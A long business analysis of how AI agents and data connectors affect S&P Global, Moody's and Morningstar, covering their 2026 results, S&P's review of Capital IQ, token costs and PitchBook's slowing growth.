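On 1 July S&P Global (2026) finished separating its Mobility division, which sells vehicle histories and other car data, leaving the company with four divisions. Pham's *S&P Global (SPGI) Q3 2026 Earnings* (2026) breaks down S&P's results for July to September, and StatementDog's *標普全球 (SPGI) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿* gives the growth rates for the same months of 2025.

| Division | Revenue | Growth over a year | Growth a year earlier | Adjusted operating margin |
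|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | $1,271 million | 2% | 12% | 66% |
| Indices | $554 million | 20% | 11% | 72% |
| Energy | $645 million | 6% | 6% | 48% |
| Market Intelligence, which includes Capital IQ | $1,263 million | 7% | 8% | 36% |

S&P's revenue, excluding $55 million of sales between divisions, was $3,678 million, up 6.8%. Market Intelligence brought in a third of the divisions' revenue but less than a quarter of their adjusted profit.

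The growth rates for the two years are only roughly comparable because in July S&P moved its shipping and trade data from Market Intelligence to Energy and some credit-risk tools to Ratings. It restated its earlier results to match (S&P Global, 2026). Still, growth in Ratings clearly slowed from 17% in the second quarter. The slowdown has no obvious connection with AI. Fees from new bond sales surged in the first half of the year and then rose only 1%.

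RTTNews' *S&P Global Raises Annual Revenue, Adj EPS View* (2026) puts S&P's net profit at $1,240 million, while Teleborsa's *S&P Global supera le attese con ricavi +7% ed eps rettificato +9%* (2026) puts it at $1,298 million. Both figures come from S&P's release, and the lower one includes a $58 million loss connected with Mobility. Adjusted earnings per share were $4.58, up 9% from a year earlier on a like-for-like basis but down 3% from the $4.73 S&P originally reported for that earlier quarter, when it still owned Mobility.

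### Which divisions an agent could do without

Suppose two investors trade an option that pays $100 for each point by which the S&P 500 closes above 7,700. S&P publishes a closing value of 7,750, so the seller owes $5,000. An agent with the share prices and share counts could calculate the index itself, though it might get 7,748 if it missed a company's share buyback. The seller would owe $5,000 either way, because the contract uses the number S&P publishes.

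Ratings work in much the same way. If the interest rate on a company's $200 million loan rises by half a percentage point when S&P lowers the company's rating below investment grade, a downgrade costs the company $1 million a year. An AI model may have detected the company's troubles months earlier, and its assessment may be more accurate, but it doesn't change the interest rate. To replace S&P, the lender and the borrower would have to agree on another source and rewrite the contract.

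A figure in Capital IQ has no authority of its own. If the database shows a company's sales as $412 million and the annual report shows $421 million, the database is wrong. Customers can switch to FactSet's figure, or an agent's, without a counterparty's agreement. Capital IQ therefore has to keep winning customers on accuracy, convenience and price.

The index business also gains when others build products on it. Funds that track S&P's indices pay the company a small percentage of the money they hold, and these fees rose 24% to $375 million in the quarter. *S&P Global Q3 Earnings Call Highlights* (Wilder, 2026) reports that exchange-traded funds alone held $6.5 trillion linked to the indices. Even if those funds had paid all of the fees, they would be paying only about $2.30 a year for every $10,000 invested, so a fund would save little by switching. The exchange operator Cboe recently extended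 its exclusive licence for S&P 500 options to 2051. In March, S&P Global licensed the index for perpetual contracts, which are derivatives with no expiry date, on the crypto exchange Hyperliquid too.

An agent could reduce this income a little by buying the 500 shares directly for a wealthy client, who would then not need a fund. A fall in the stock market is a much bigger danger. If share prices dropped by 20% and stayed there, fees linked to fund assets would fall by about as much, or $75 million a quarter.

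The energy division falls somewhere between indices and Capital IQ. Its Platts business assesses the prices of oil and other commodities, and a contract for a cargo may set the price as the Platts figure on a certain day plus a dollar a barrel. Many of the trades behind these assessments are private, so an agent can't find them in public filings. But the division also sells research and general energy data, and contracts don't depend on who supplies those.

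Market Intelligence also has some businesses that are more exposed to agents than others. In July, S&P Global divided it into Enterprise Solutions and Kensho Data & Platforms (S&P Global, 2026). Enterprise Solutions sells software for running financial markets, along with prices for assets that rarely trade. Some of these prices reflect a consensus of several firms' valuations, and an agent can't look any of them up in a company's accounts. Kensho Data & Platforms, which contains Capital IQ, is the unit an agent could most easily do without.

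### Supplying Claude while competing with it

S&P supplies Claude through the Capital IQ connector, which is the pitch builder's default source, and through its own plugin for company profiles and earnings previews. Customers pay S&P through their data subscriptions, so the plugin mainly gives them another reason to renew, but not a strong one, because a bank's engineers could adapt the plugin's instructions to FactSet's data.

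Kensho Data, named after an AI company that S&P acquired in 2018, is the unit responsible for delivering data to AI systems. S&P calls it the "AI delivery layer" for Market Intelligence. The July reorganisation also gave the team behind Capital IQ's software the job of releasing more skills and applications. So S&P was planning to supply agents on a larger scale less than four months before it put most of this business under review.

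S&P has meanwhile been adding its own AI tools to Capital IQ Pro, the current version of the software. In July S&P Global Market Intelligence (2026) announced a tool for bankers, developed with a company called Farsight. In October S&P Global expanded ChatIQ, which answers questions from the company's data, documents and news. ChatIQ Spreadsheets builds and checks Excel models, and ChatIQ Presentations, which is still experimental, makes slides. The last two overlap with Anthropic's model builder and pitch builder.

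The spreadsheet tool may protect Capital IQ better than the connector does. It fills a model with Capital IQ formulas that fetch new figures whenever the user refreshes the workbook, so if a bank cancelled its subscription, its models would presumably stop updating. An agent that copies figures into a workbook through a connector doesn't create this dependence.

### The review of Capital IQ

The first reports appeared in early September. *Finans dünyasında dev bölünme hazırlığı*, in the Turkish business newspaper Ekonomim, described early discussions about separating Capital IQ Pro, perhaps as a listed company. It put the unit's value in the high single-digit billions of dollars. S&P did not comment at the time.

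The review that S&P announced in October covers Capital IQ and associated data businesses, which make up most of Kensho Data & Platforms. S&P has not settled exactly what would go, but it expects to keep three things:

- RatingsDirect, where subscribers read S&P's credit ratings and research.
- RatingsXpress, which feeds those ratings into customers' own systems.
- Enterprise Solutions.

Separating Capital IQ from the ratings business would be awkward because customers use RatingsDirect inside Capital IQ Pro. S&P redesigned its company and sector pages there in the same October update that expanded ChatIQ. To keep showing ratings to these customers, S&P would need either an agreement with Capital IQ's new owner or its own software. 星島日報's *標普全球考慮分拆 金融數據與AI業務* (2026) reports that the AI unit is part of the business under review, so the new owner would probably also take over much of what S&P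 now supplies to Claude.

S&P says it is reviewing Capital IQ because separate ownership could bring the business more focused investment and help it innovate and grow faster. On the results call, chief executive Martina Cheung described the review as "putting our investment where we are strongest". She named those areas as credit, equities and commodities, and called S&P a "trust anchor" in those markets.

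Executives were positive about AI. They cited growing demand for data that AI systems can use as one reason for S&P's good quarter and better outlook, and Cheung said that technological change brings major opportunities. S&P was more cautious in its forecasts. It raised its 2026 revenue growth forecast to between 7.4% and 8.4%, but attributed the increase to Ratings and Indices. It kept the range for Market Intelligence at 5.5% to 7%, although it now expects a result slightly above the midpoint.

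S&P has set no deadline and does not promise a deal, according to TradingCenter.it's *Azioni S&P Global, ricavi +7% e revisione di Capital IQ*. No bidder's name appears to be public. The main news since October is a late November report in Mint, *Cognizant in talks to take over parts of S&P Global's Capital IQ*, that about 1,500 data and operations staff in India might move to Cognizant, an IT services company. S&P declined to comment.

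Phil Fersht, who runs the research firm HFS Research, told Mint that this was a typical step before a sale because it makes a business "lighter and more sellable". The saving would be small, since these employees cost perhaps $38 million to $45 million a year, a little over 1% of Market Intelligence's adjusted costs. But if AI soon does much of the data collection, a buyer would find a service contract easier to shrink than a workforce. The move could also be unrelated to a sale, since Cognizant did this work before S&P brought it in-house.

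Investors hardly reacted to the review. At $450.29, S&P's shares were almost unchanged from the previous day's close of $450.65. 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P Global Drops 4.2% Despite Earnings Beat as Spin Review Spooks Investors* (2026) measures the fall from that morning's opening price of $470. The shares were at $461.24 on 30 November, which valued S&P at $133.7 billion, according to MarketBeat's *156,650 Shares in S&P Global Inc. $SPGI Bought by CapitalatWork S.A*. If Capital IQ is worth $8 billion, it accounts for about 6% of that, so a 20% change in its value would move S&P's shares by little more than 1%.

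S&P Global has announced that Cheung will speak at a Goldman Sachs conference on 8 December. Investors will probably ask about the review.

### Is S&P shedding the part most exposed to AI?

The businesses S&P wants to keep suggest that it is. RatingsDirect and RatingsXpress deliver S&P's own opinions, and Enterprise Solutions has prices that aren't in public filings. Much of what S&P may give up is standardised company accounts, which Claude's skill for comparables treats as interchangeable with FactSet's. Cheung's explanation also suggests this. If S&P wants to invest where it is strongest, it evidently doesn't consider Capital IQ one of its strongest businesses.

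S&P has also been selling off other software. In January it completed the sale of EDM and thinkFolio, two Market Intelligence businesses, to the private equity firm STG (S&P Global, 2026). In April it agreed to sell its geoscience and petroleum engineering software to SLB, an energy technology company, and said it wanted to concentrate on proprietary data (S&P Global, 2026). SLB will help distribute that data.

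However, S&P could have a purely financial motive for separating Capital IQ. If half of Market Intelligence left the company, and that half earned the division's average margin, the combined adjusted margin of S&P's divisions would rise from about 54% to 57% without any of them becoming more profitable. Investors often pay more for a company with higher margins, so S&P would have this motive even if AI agents didn't exist.

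### Or separating a sound business?

Market Intelligence appears healthy. Its subscription revenue rose 6% to $1,049 million, its costs grew more slowly than its revenue, and its adjusted profit rose 10%. S&P has previously parted with Mobility, a healthy business whose revenue was growing 8% a year, at a 43% margin, in the third quarter of 2025.

These results cover the whole division, though, and Capital IQ may be doing worse than average. If the businesses under review brought in half of the division's revenue and grew only 4%, the other half would need to grow about 10% for the total to reach 7%. That is possible, because the division's fees based on customers' activity, such as the number of trades they process, grew 11%.

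The argument that Capital IQ needs an owner willing to invest in it also seems inconsistent with what S&P told investors in October 2025. Executives said that years of investment in Kensho had made innovation cheap and that Market Intelligence did not need a large increase in AI spending. S&P also has money to invest. It plans to buy back more than $7 billion of its own shares in 2026, which is close to the reported value of Capital IQ. It could pay for faster development, but apparently expects a better return from using the money elsewhere.

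The most likely explanation is that Capital IQ is still a sound business, but S&P doubts that it can defend Capital IQ as well as it can defend an index or a rating. AI is a good reason for that doubt, but S&P has not cited it as the reason for the review.

### What a price and customer renewals would show

A sale price would be informative only alongside the profit that goes with it, and that depends on which businesses S&P includes. At $8 billion, the price could look generous or poor:

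| Yearly EBITDA of the businesses sold | Price as a multiple of EBITDA |
|---|---|
| $400 million | 20 |
| $600 million | 13 |
| $800 million | 10 |

If S&P Global sells Capital IQ, the price can be compared with FactSet's valuation. FactSet's value, including debt, fell from 21 times EBITDA in August 2025 to about 12 times in March 2026, when fear of AI was intense, according to CNA's *AI fears temper interest as private equity firms weigh data company deals*. A multiple near 20 would suggest that the buyer expected Capital IQ to last, and one near 10 that the buyer shared the fears of March. FactSet's shares have risen a lot since March, so the fairest comparison would be with its multiple on the day of the sale.

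The terms of a sale could be as useful as the price in judging S&P's confidence in Capital IQ. CNA reported that the private equity firms Thoma Bravo and Hellman & Friedman had considered buying FactSet, but that uncertainty about AI, which had made it cheap, also made buyers hesitate. A buyer with the same worry about Capital IQ might offer less upfront, with more to be paid later if revenue holds up. If S&P accepted such an offer, or kept a large stake, it would be risking its own money on Capital IQ's future. Insisting on cash and a complete exit would fit better with wanting to be rid of the risk.

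Renewals would be the most direct evidence if S&P measured them by value, because a bank that renews at a 15% discount still counts as a retained customer. Retention above 95% by value, the level FactSet reports, would support the view that Capital IQ is sound, especially if it held among banks that already use agents. Falling retention would be harder to interpret, since some customers might leave because of disruption from the separation.

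If S&P lists Capital IQ on the stock market, it will have to publish separate accounts for the business, including its growth and profit in earlier years. A private equity buyer could keep most of this information to itself.

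## Moody's, which sells credit ratings and company records

Moody's, like S&P Global, sells credit ratings and company data. Moody's Investors Service rates debt, and Moody's Analytics sells data, research and software to banks, insurers and others who need to judge risk. In the first quarter of 2026, ratings revenue was a record $1.15 billion and analytics revenue was $926 million, each up 8%, according to The Business Times' *Moody's profit rises on strong analytics growth, lifts annual forecast* (2026).

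### Why agents compete with only one of the two businesses

A company that wants to sell a bond pays Moody's to rate it, because investors usually accept a lower interest rate on rated debt. On a $500 million bond, an interest rate 0.2 percentage points lower saves the company $1 million a year. As with S&P's ratings, an investor's AI agent can assess the borrower but can't replace the rating. The investor also can't cancel the rating fee, because the borrower pays it.

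The users of Moody's Analytics pay for it themselves, nearly always by subscription, and can cancel if an agent does the job well enough. Moody's tracks these subscriptions by annualized recurring revenue (ARR), its own estimate of what its recurring contracts are worth (Moody's, 2026). ARR is similar to FactSet's ASV. Statementdog's *穆迪 (MCO) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a transcript of the company's July earnings call, gives the growth of each part. The last column is a rough judgement of how far an agent could do without each part.

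| Part of analytics | ARR growth in the year to June | What an agent could do without Moody's |
|---|---|---|
| Client checks (KYC) | 13% | Search public registers and news, country by country |
| Lending and risk software for banks | 10% | Draft credit memos, but not easily replace a bank's approved system |
| Insurance | 9% | Little, because insurers buy models of floods and storms |
| Ratings feeds and Orbis, a database of companies | 8% | Collect published accounts, but not license the ratings |
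| Research | 6% | Summarise news and filings, but not Moody's own research |

Research grew most slowly. Anthropic's agents can hardly have caused the difference, even though language models are best at reading and summarising documents, because these figures end in June, less than two months after the agents' launch.

### A compliance check inside Claude

On 5 May, the day its shares fell, Moody's announced an app that works in Claude's desktop, web and enterprise versions. Anthropic suggests using the app's ratings and company records for compliance, credit analysis and finding new business. Moody's was also introducing Claude to its staff.

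A simplified example shows how Anthropic and Moody's might divide the work. A furniture importer applies for a bank account and names one major owner, Anna, on its form. The bank, which subscribes to Claude and to Moody's ownership and screening data, wants to identify everyone who owns at least 25% of the importer.

1. **Finding the company.** Claude reads the form and sends the importer's name, address and registration number to Moody's. Moody's finds the matching record.
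2. **Tracing the owners.** Moody's returns the shareholders and the people behind them. Companies A and B each own half of the importer. Anna owns 60% of A. Ben owns 40% of A and 30% of B, and many small investors own the rest of B.
3. **Adding up the stakes.** Claude calculates that Anna owns 30% of the importer (0.6 × 50%). Ben owns 20% through A and 15% through B, or 35% in total, although the form doesn't mention him.
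4. **Screening the names.** Moody's finds a person on a sanctions list with Ben's name. Claude compares the dates of birth, sees that they differ and marks the match as probably false.
5. **Writing the file.** Claude drafts a note with links to the records and lists Ben as a missing owner. A compliance officer asks the importer for an explanation and decides whether to accept it as a client.

Neither of Ben's stakes alone reaches 25%, so a search that followed only one of them would have missed him. Adding the stakes is easy once someone has linked both companies to the same Ben. Claude could try to make that link from public registers, but it would have to search each country's register separately, and some charge for access or restrict it. But if Moody's record of B's shareholders is out of date, Claude's total will be wrong even though its arithmetic is correct.

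The example suggests that Moody's ownership data is safer than its compliance software. Chief executive Rob Fauber said that the software's screening tools cut false alerts by about half. A bank that does the check in Claude still needs the data but may need less of the software. It can also compare Moody's with Dun & Bradstreet, whose business records Claude can also access.

### Who pays for the tokens

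Moody's pays for the tokens used in its own AI products, but customers who reach its data through Claude pay for the tokens themselves. This difference matters most when an agent repeats its queries, which The Information warns may happen.

Repeated queries cost more than one might expect. At each step, the software normally sends the model the request and all the earlier results again. Suppose the request takes up 5,000 tokens, and so does each set of results. An agent that makes four queries runs the model five times, reading 5,000 tokens the first time, 10,000 the second and 25,000 the last, or 75,000 altogether. If it repeats itself and makes 12 queries, it runs the model 13 times and reads 455,000 tokens. Three times as many queries cost about six times as much. (AI companies often charge less for text the model has already read, which would soften the increase.)

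Suppose a bank runs 20,000 checks a year and tokens cost $5 per million. Suppose also that Moody's charges $100,000 a year for the data alone, or $110,000 for its own AI product, including $10,000 for tokens. These prices are invented, and the example ignores output tokens.

| | 4 queries per check | 12 queries per check |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly token bill | $7,500 | $45,500 |
| Bank's total cost if it uses Claude | $107,500 | $145,500 |
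| What Moody's keeps if the bank uses Claude | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| What Moody's keeps if the bank uses Moody's AI product | $102,500 | $64,500 |

Moody's revenue is steady in every case, but its profit on its own product falls by more than a third if the agent repeats itself. It could protect that profit by charging by usage, but then its revenue would vary from month to month. Investors have long valued these companies for their predictable subscriptions, so they would probably dislike either outcome.

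If the customer pays the bill instead, the bank in the example spends $38,000 more and gets nothing extra, so it may limit the agent's use or demand cheaper data at the next renewal. Moody's therefore has a reason to help its customers use fewer tokens. An executive told investors in June that Moody's can package its data with instructions that help an agent use it quickly. If those instructions cut the queries from 12 to four, the bank would save an amount equal to more than a third of the data's price.

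Moody's limits the costs of its own products partly by sending each task to a suitable model instead of always using the most expensive one. Chief financial officer Noemie Heuland said in July that the company was not experiencing the explosion in token costs that others had described. The accounts support this so far, since the adjusted operating margin in analytics rose by 1.5 percentage points in the second quarter. But the risk may grow, because Fauber wants to go beyond supplying data through connectors and do more of the customer's work in Moody's own agents. Moody's would then pay for more of the tokens.

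### Results in the second and third quarters

Moody's revenue grew 15% in the second quarter of 2026, and most of the increase came from ratings.

| April to June 2026 | Ratings | Analytics |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue growth over a year | 25% | 4%, or 8% organic |
| Recurring revenue growth | 6% | 7%, or 9% organic |
| Change in transaction revenue | up 34% | down 72% |
| Adjusted operating margin | 68.3% | 33.6% |

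Reported revenue understates growth in Moody's analytics business because the company had sold some businesses and was deliberately giving up one-off sales, which now make up 1% of analytics revenue. Annualized recurring revenue rose nearly 9% to about $3.7 billion, compared with 7.1% growth in FactSet's annual subscription value at the end of May. Retention over the previous 12 months was 95%.

Some of that growth came from moving customers to newer, more expensive packages. Banks that switch to Moody's new lending software pay noticeably more when they renew, according to Heuland. Insurers are moving from programs on their own computers to a cloud service. Both packages include AI features, so it is hard to tell whether customers are paying more because they want the AI or because Moody's is retiring the old version.

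Executives were enthusiastic about AI products but gave few figures. Customers were using or trying more than 100 MCP and similar connections, mostly for research, company records, news, economic data and credit models. Some very large banks were among the first to pay. Moody's had also put its data into an Amazon AI product and released a skill for Microsoft's Copilot. When Toni Kaplan, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, asked how much MCP was adding to growth, Fauber said momentum was good and customers were willing to pay, but he didn't give an amount.

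Moody's also expects AI to reduce its own costs. It extended a restructuring programme to the end of 2027 and expects the whole programme to save $300 million to $350 million a year, partly through wider use of AI.

The third quarter was much weaker. Revenue rose only 0.8% to $2.023 billion, according to dpa-AFX's *Moody's Corp. Bottom Line Rises In Q3* (2026). Teleborsa's *Moody's verso una seduta in rosso dopo la trimestrale sotto le attese* (2026) reports that organic growth was 3% and that analysts had expected revenue of $2.08 billion. Adjusted earnings per share rose 6% to $4.14, also below expectations.

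The slowdown probably came from ratings. Analytics brings in a little under half of Moody's revenue. If it again grew 8% organically, ratings revenue must have fallen by about 1%, because the group grew only 3%. In July Heuland had forecast a small rise in ratings revenue. S&P's ratings revenue grew only 2% in the same months, which suggests the cause was the bond market rather than a problem at Moody's.

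Moody's kept its forecast of high single-digit revenue growth for the full year, and its shares stood at $462.90 before the market opened on results day, up 2.7%, according to dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP* (2026). (Teleborsa had them down about 3% before the opening.)

### How borrowing for data centres pays Moody's

Technology companies are borrowing heavily to build data centres for AI, and many investors who lend to them want ratings. By late July the hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres, had issued more debt in 2026 than in the previous three years combined, Fauber said. Smaller developers borrow too, and Moody's rated a financing of roughly $4 billion for Beacon Point, a data centre campus that Hut 8 is developing. Power companies and chip makers also need money to supply such projects.

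AI was only one cause of the second quarter's growth. Moody's rated more than $2 trillion of debt, up 33% from a year earlier. About 20% of debt issues above $5 billion were connected with AI. Excluding data centres and hyperscalers, the volume of debt still grew by at least 10% in the first half.

Moody's ratings revenue doesn't always rise in proportion to debt issuance. Frequent bond issuers pay Moody's less per dollar borrowed, and hyperscalers are now among them. In July Moody's raised its forecast for the year's debt issuance from low to mid single-digit growth but left its ratings revenue forecast unchanged, because more of the new debt would come from data centres and banks. Complicated project loans bring in higher fees, and their borrowers sometimes also pay Moody's for an early opinion on how to structure the debt.

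Still, ratings added far more to revenue than analytics did. Ratings revenue was about $1 billion a quarter in early 2025, so a 25% rise adds about $250 million a quarter. Analytics ARR grew by about $300 million over the year, which adds about $75 million a quarter. If AI debt accounted for even a third of the rise in ratings revenue, it added more than AI products could have, even if they brought in all the growth in analytics subscriptions.

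The ratings income is less dependable, though, because most of it comes from new borrowing. If hyperscalers borrow $100 billion one year and $150 billion in each of the next two, fees at a constant rate rise by half in the second year and don't grow in the third. Something similar happened on a small scale in the third quarter, after borrowers issued some of the year's debt early, in a record June. Moody's keeps part of the gain because it also charges borrowers for monitoring their debt after it is issued. This recurring revenue reached $369 million in the second quarter, up 6%.

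American companies issued 24.5% more bonds in the first nine months of 2026 than a year earlier, according to Fitch figures in The Tribune's *US credit outlook remains broadly benign despite higher rates, AI funding risks* (2026). ETV Bharat's *Moody's Ratings Expects Global Credit Conditions To Worsen In 2027* (2026) reports that Moody's analysts expect AI investment to approach $1 trillion in 2027 but to grow more slowly. They also expect investors to examine more closely whether data centres earn enough to repay their debt.

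If agents disappointed their users, technology companies would borrow less, but Moody's data subscriptions would face less competition. Fitch describes a different danger, in which cheap AI models that anyone can download reduce what AI companies can charge and lead them to cut investment. Borrowing would fall then too, but the analytics business might get no relief, because those models would also make it cheaper for an agent to search public registers without Moody's. Heuland expects cheaper tokens to help Moody's, because customers would use AI more. That seems likely for ownership records and credit models, which an agent would still need to buy, but less likely for summaries of public information.

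## Morningstar, which sells fund ratings and private-company data

Investors know Morningstar best for rating funds from one to five stars, but about a quarter of its revenue comes from PitchBook, its database of private companies. In 2026 clients began using PitchBook's data heavily through Claude and other AI assistants, yet PitchBook's revenue growth slowed.

### What Morningstar sells

Morningstar (2026) reported revenue of $672.1 million for July to September. The table's last column is a rough judgement of what each division's products depend on.

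| Division | Share of revenue | What it sells | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct Platform | 33% | Fund data, ratings and research, and software for fund managers and advisers | Public filings, data from fund companies, analysts' judgement |
| PitchBook | 26% | Records of private companies, deals and funds | Public sources and privately gathered information |
| Credit | 16% | Credit ratings, which borrowers mostly pay for | Analysts' judgement |
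| Indexes and Sustainalytics | 10% | Stock indices, and research on environmental and social risks | Published rules, company data, judgement |
| Wealth | 9% | Ready-made portfolios for advisers, and a website for individual investors | Judgement and reputation |
| Retirement | 6% | Management of retirement accounts | Judgement, in a heavily regulated market |

Even where funds must publish their data, Morningstar often gets it sooner. American mutual funds disclose their holdings on a public form only once a quarter, 60 days after the quarter ends, so on 28 August an agent reading free filings might find nothing newer than a fund's holdings on 31 March. Morningstar usually receives holdings from the fund company within 10 to 15 days of the end of the month or quarter, according to its *2026 Updated IR Q&A and Categories* (2026). It also collects data on separately managed accounts and pooled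 pension investments, which have no comparable public filings.

Morningstar also keeps the records of funds that have closed. Suppose eight out of ten funds return 8% a year, while the other two lose 10% and shut down. The survivors' average return is 8%, but the average for all ten is 4.4%. An agent that finds only the funds that still exist would report 8%.

The star rating compares a fund's past returns, adjusted for risk, with those of similar funds. An agent with good data could calculate something close to it, but fund companies pay to use Morningstar's own stars in their marketing. Another rating, from Gold to Negative, assesses how a fund is likely to perform. At Morningstar's shareholders' meeting on 7 May, Laura Lutton, who leads its fund research, said that firms distributing funds sometimes insist on a rating from an analyst and not just from a formula (Morningstar, 2026). An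 agent's opinion presumably wouldn't satisfy them either.

### How PitchBook learns about private deals

Suppose a small software company announces that it has raised $20 million. An agent can find the amount, the date and the main investor in the press release and news coverage, but probably not the share of the company that the investors received. A 10% share would value the company at $200 million, and a 25% share would value it at $80 million.

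The agent also needs the terms of the deal to value the investors' stake. Investors in young companies often have the right to get their money back before other shareholders receive anything. If someone later buys the software company for $15 million, an ordinary 10% stake pays $1.5 million, while investors with this right take all $15 million.

PitchBook starts from the same public sources as the agent, then adds what it learns from surveys, freedom of information requests, journalists' reporting and conversations with companies. Nizar Tarhuni, PitchBook's head of research, says clients have also directly supplied more than 500,000 data points, including valuations, company finances and fund returns. They share this information because many of PitchBook's more than 100,000 users are potential investors or buyers.

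PitchBook has also found a way to get companies to correct its estimates. It published a model's valuations of 15,000 private companies, expecting some to be wrong. When companies called to object, PitchBook asked them for better figures and updated the model. An agent can estimate a valuation too, but a company has little reason to correct an estimate that only one analyst has seen.

Rod Diefendorf, PitchBook's president, told shareholders that 90% of the profiles users view contain proprietary data. This suggests that an agent restricted to the open web would usually miss something. The percentage doesn't measure how much it would miss, because a profile counts even if only one figure in it is proprietary and the user wanted only the public data.

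### Where cheaper rivals can come close

PitchBook is losing the most customers among companies that use it to build sales lists, such as a list of 500 transport companies with their sizes and managers' names. Much of this information is on the companies' websites, where an AI-based rival can collect it cheaply, and a sales team doesn't need to know the terms of each company's last funding round.

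UBS analyst Alex Kramm said at the May meeting that clients had told him cheap AI-based providers were competing well, even for corporate acquisition work. Diefendorf didn't dispute this and later conceded that for some uses "good enough might be good enough". He argued that clients making large decisions need more.

PitchBook's two weak client groups are companies, which make up 28% of its clients, and venture capital firms, which invest in young companies and make up 15%. Together they probably bring in less than 43% of revenue, because PitchBook's largest contracts cover whole firms. About 10% of customers have such contracts, and those customers account for around 40% of users.

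PitchBook plans to attract more companies that want simple lists. In two years it doubled its coverage of companies without institutional investors to 10 million, and it aims to reach 20 million by the end of 2026. Much of this information is presumably public, so PitchBook may be expanding fastest in the records that rivals can most easily reproduce.

AI companies pay Morningstar's PitchBook for basic company data that is largely public. They have some of the world's most capable agents and could collect these facts themselves, so they evidently still find a clean dataset worth buying. Morningstar has not said how much they pay.

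### What subscribers get through Claude and other assistants

Morningstar and PitchBook were already available in Claude when Anthropic launched its ten agents. Morningstar had opened apps in ChatGPT to licensed users the previous December (Morningstar, 2025). Perplexity, an AI search company, added both services in May, and Google announced connections for its Gemini Enterprise assistant in August. Morningstar says only eligible subscribers can use the Google connections.

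PitchBook is trying several ways of charging:

| Form of access | Who can use it | What it offers | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essential connector | Users of some assistants, without a PitchBook licence | Basic company and deal data | The AI company |
| Premium connector | People with a PitchBook licence | Most of PitchBook's data and research | The client, at no extra charge for now |
| Connector-only seats (pilot) | Extra staff at a firm with at least one full licence | The premium connector without PitchBook's software | The client, by the seat |
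| Direct connection (test) | Firms that want a data link of their own | PitchBook's data | The client, by consumption |

People who pay for Perplexity but don't subscribe to PitchBook get the basic data, up to a monthly limit. Morningstar's own connector is for people licensed to use its Direct software or its suite for advisers, though data clients can license it separately.

Between July and October, total calls to the premium connector rose from 1 million to 13 million. But clients paid nothing extra for the additional 12 million calls, and PitchBook's revenue was only $0.9 million higher in the third quarter than in the second. FactSet's surge in queries also added little revenue at first.

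Morningstar hopes the connectors will persuade clients to buy more at renewal. Diefendorf described a client that had just bought many more seats because its staff wanted to reach PitchBook through a language model. In the third quarter another large renewal added new connector users. Licensed users rose 4.6% over the year, after staying roughly flat in the second quarter. That increase includes the new connector users, so much of it may come from one client.

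One shareholder suggested that agents might make 25 to 100 times as many queries as people, and asked how Morningstar planned to move from charging per seat to charging by use. Julie Willoughby, the chief revenue officer, said the company already offered usage-based pricing, but clients weren't ready to switch. Kunal Kapoor, the chief executive, added that clients want to know what they will pay.

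Kapoor also said Morningstar had failed to get full value from the companies that began distributing its data 20 years ago. This is one reason Morningstar often requires people to hold a seat before they can use its data through an AI company.

### What a research brand risks inside an assistant

Morningstar has welcomed its place in Claude. Anthropic's May announcement included an endorsement from Morningstar and PitchBook, which promised users better answers as well as faster ones. Two days later Kapoor told shareholders that people may accept a language model's answer when they are only 75% to 80% sure of it, but want a trusted source when the answer matters to a client.

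Suppose an adviser asks Claude whether a client should keep a bond fund. Claude answers in five sentences, one of them based on a Morningstar analyst's report. The adviser's firm has already paid for the data, so Morningstar loses nothing that day. But the adviser hasn't opened Morningstar's software or read the analyst's reasoning. If the firm later asks its staff which subscriptions they use, the adviser may remember using only Claude.

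When investors raised this risk, Morningstar answered in August that it still licenses its content to clients itself, so it can set prices to match the content's value. That arrangement protects its right to charge clients, but doesn't ensure that readers still recognise the value of what they are paying for.

Morningstar could eventually find it harder to collect data if its brand became less familiar. Fund companies send it timely information partly because advisers and investors use Morningstar to choose funds. If those advisers and investors moved to AI assistants, a fund company might prefer to supply the AI companies directly. There is no sign of this yet, and an AI company would still have to put thousands of funds' data into a common form.

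The website for individual investors faces a more immediate risk because it earns money from advertising as well as subscriptions, and someone who gets Morningstar's view from an AI assistant doesn't see the ads. Lower advertising sales held back the Wealth division in the third quarter, although Morningstar did not attribute them to AI.

Crediting the source reduces the problem. Morningstar says the Google connections will show where information comes from, and it describes Perplexity's answers as citation-based. But a credit can attach Morningstar's name to an assistant's mistake. Morningstar's analysts have strongly criticised some funds that limit when investors can withdraw their money. If an assistant repeats such a fund's returns but leaves out their criticism, a reader who invests and can't withdraw their money may blame Morningstar.

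Distributing data through AI companies could also compromise the independence that Morningstar presents as one of its main strengths. PitchBook's analysts now cover private companies including Anthropic and OpenAI, whose assistants also carry PitchBook's data. A harsh report on either company could strain the business relationship. Morningstar has long handled a similar conflict, because it sells data and software to the fund companies whose funds it rates. But there are far fewer leading AI companies than fund companies, so losing one as a distributor could hurt Morningstar more than losing a fund company as a customer.

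PitchBook protects part of its brand by keeping its most distinctive work out of the connectors. Clients must open PitchBook's own software to see its valuation estimates, fund manager scores and predictions of which start-ups investors will be able to sell. This gives them a reason to keep using the software. But someone who works only in Claude may use another company's estimate without knowing that PitchBook has one.

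### Growth slowed at PitchBook, but not because of agents, management says

Morningstar's organic revenue grew at the same rate in both quarters after Anthropic's launch. The 2025 figures come from Morningstar's *2025 Annual Report*, and Morningstar (2026) published the second-quarter figures in July.

| Organic revenue growth | 2025 | April to June 2026 | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
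| Whole company | 8.0% | 6.8% | 6.8% |
| Direct Platform | 5.7% | 4.8% | 6.2% |
| PitchBook | 8.5% | 4.9% | 4.0% |
| Credit | 20.9% | 23.3% | 19.1% |

Part of Morningstar's slowdown from 2025 is due to its decision to close two products. Without the closures, growth would have been 8.2% in the second quarter and 7.8% in the third. Strong growth in credit ratings made up for some of the weakness at PitchBook.

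Morningstar attributed this weakness to venture capital and corporate clients, and did not blame agents. Tarhuni indirectly blamed the AI boom for the trouble in venture capital. Investors are putting money into new AI companies, while older start-ups lose value and take longer to sell. Venture capital firms therefore have less money to reinvest, and Diefendorf said there are fewer of them than five years ago. He and Tarhuni said the corporate clients leaving were mainly those that used PitchBook for purposes other than acquisitions.

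These explanations are plausible, but they don't rule out competition from AI. The corporate clients most likely to leave have the simplest needs, which an agent or a cheap rival can most easily meet. But Morningstar says private equity firms and investment banks are using more of its data as they adopt AI tools to find and check deals. If agents were already a good substitute for PitchBook, these clients should be leaving too.

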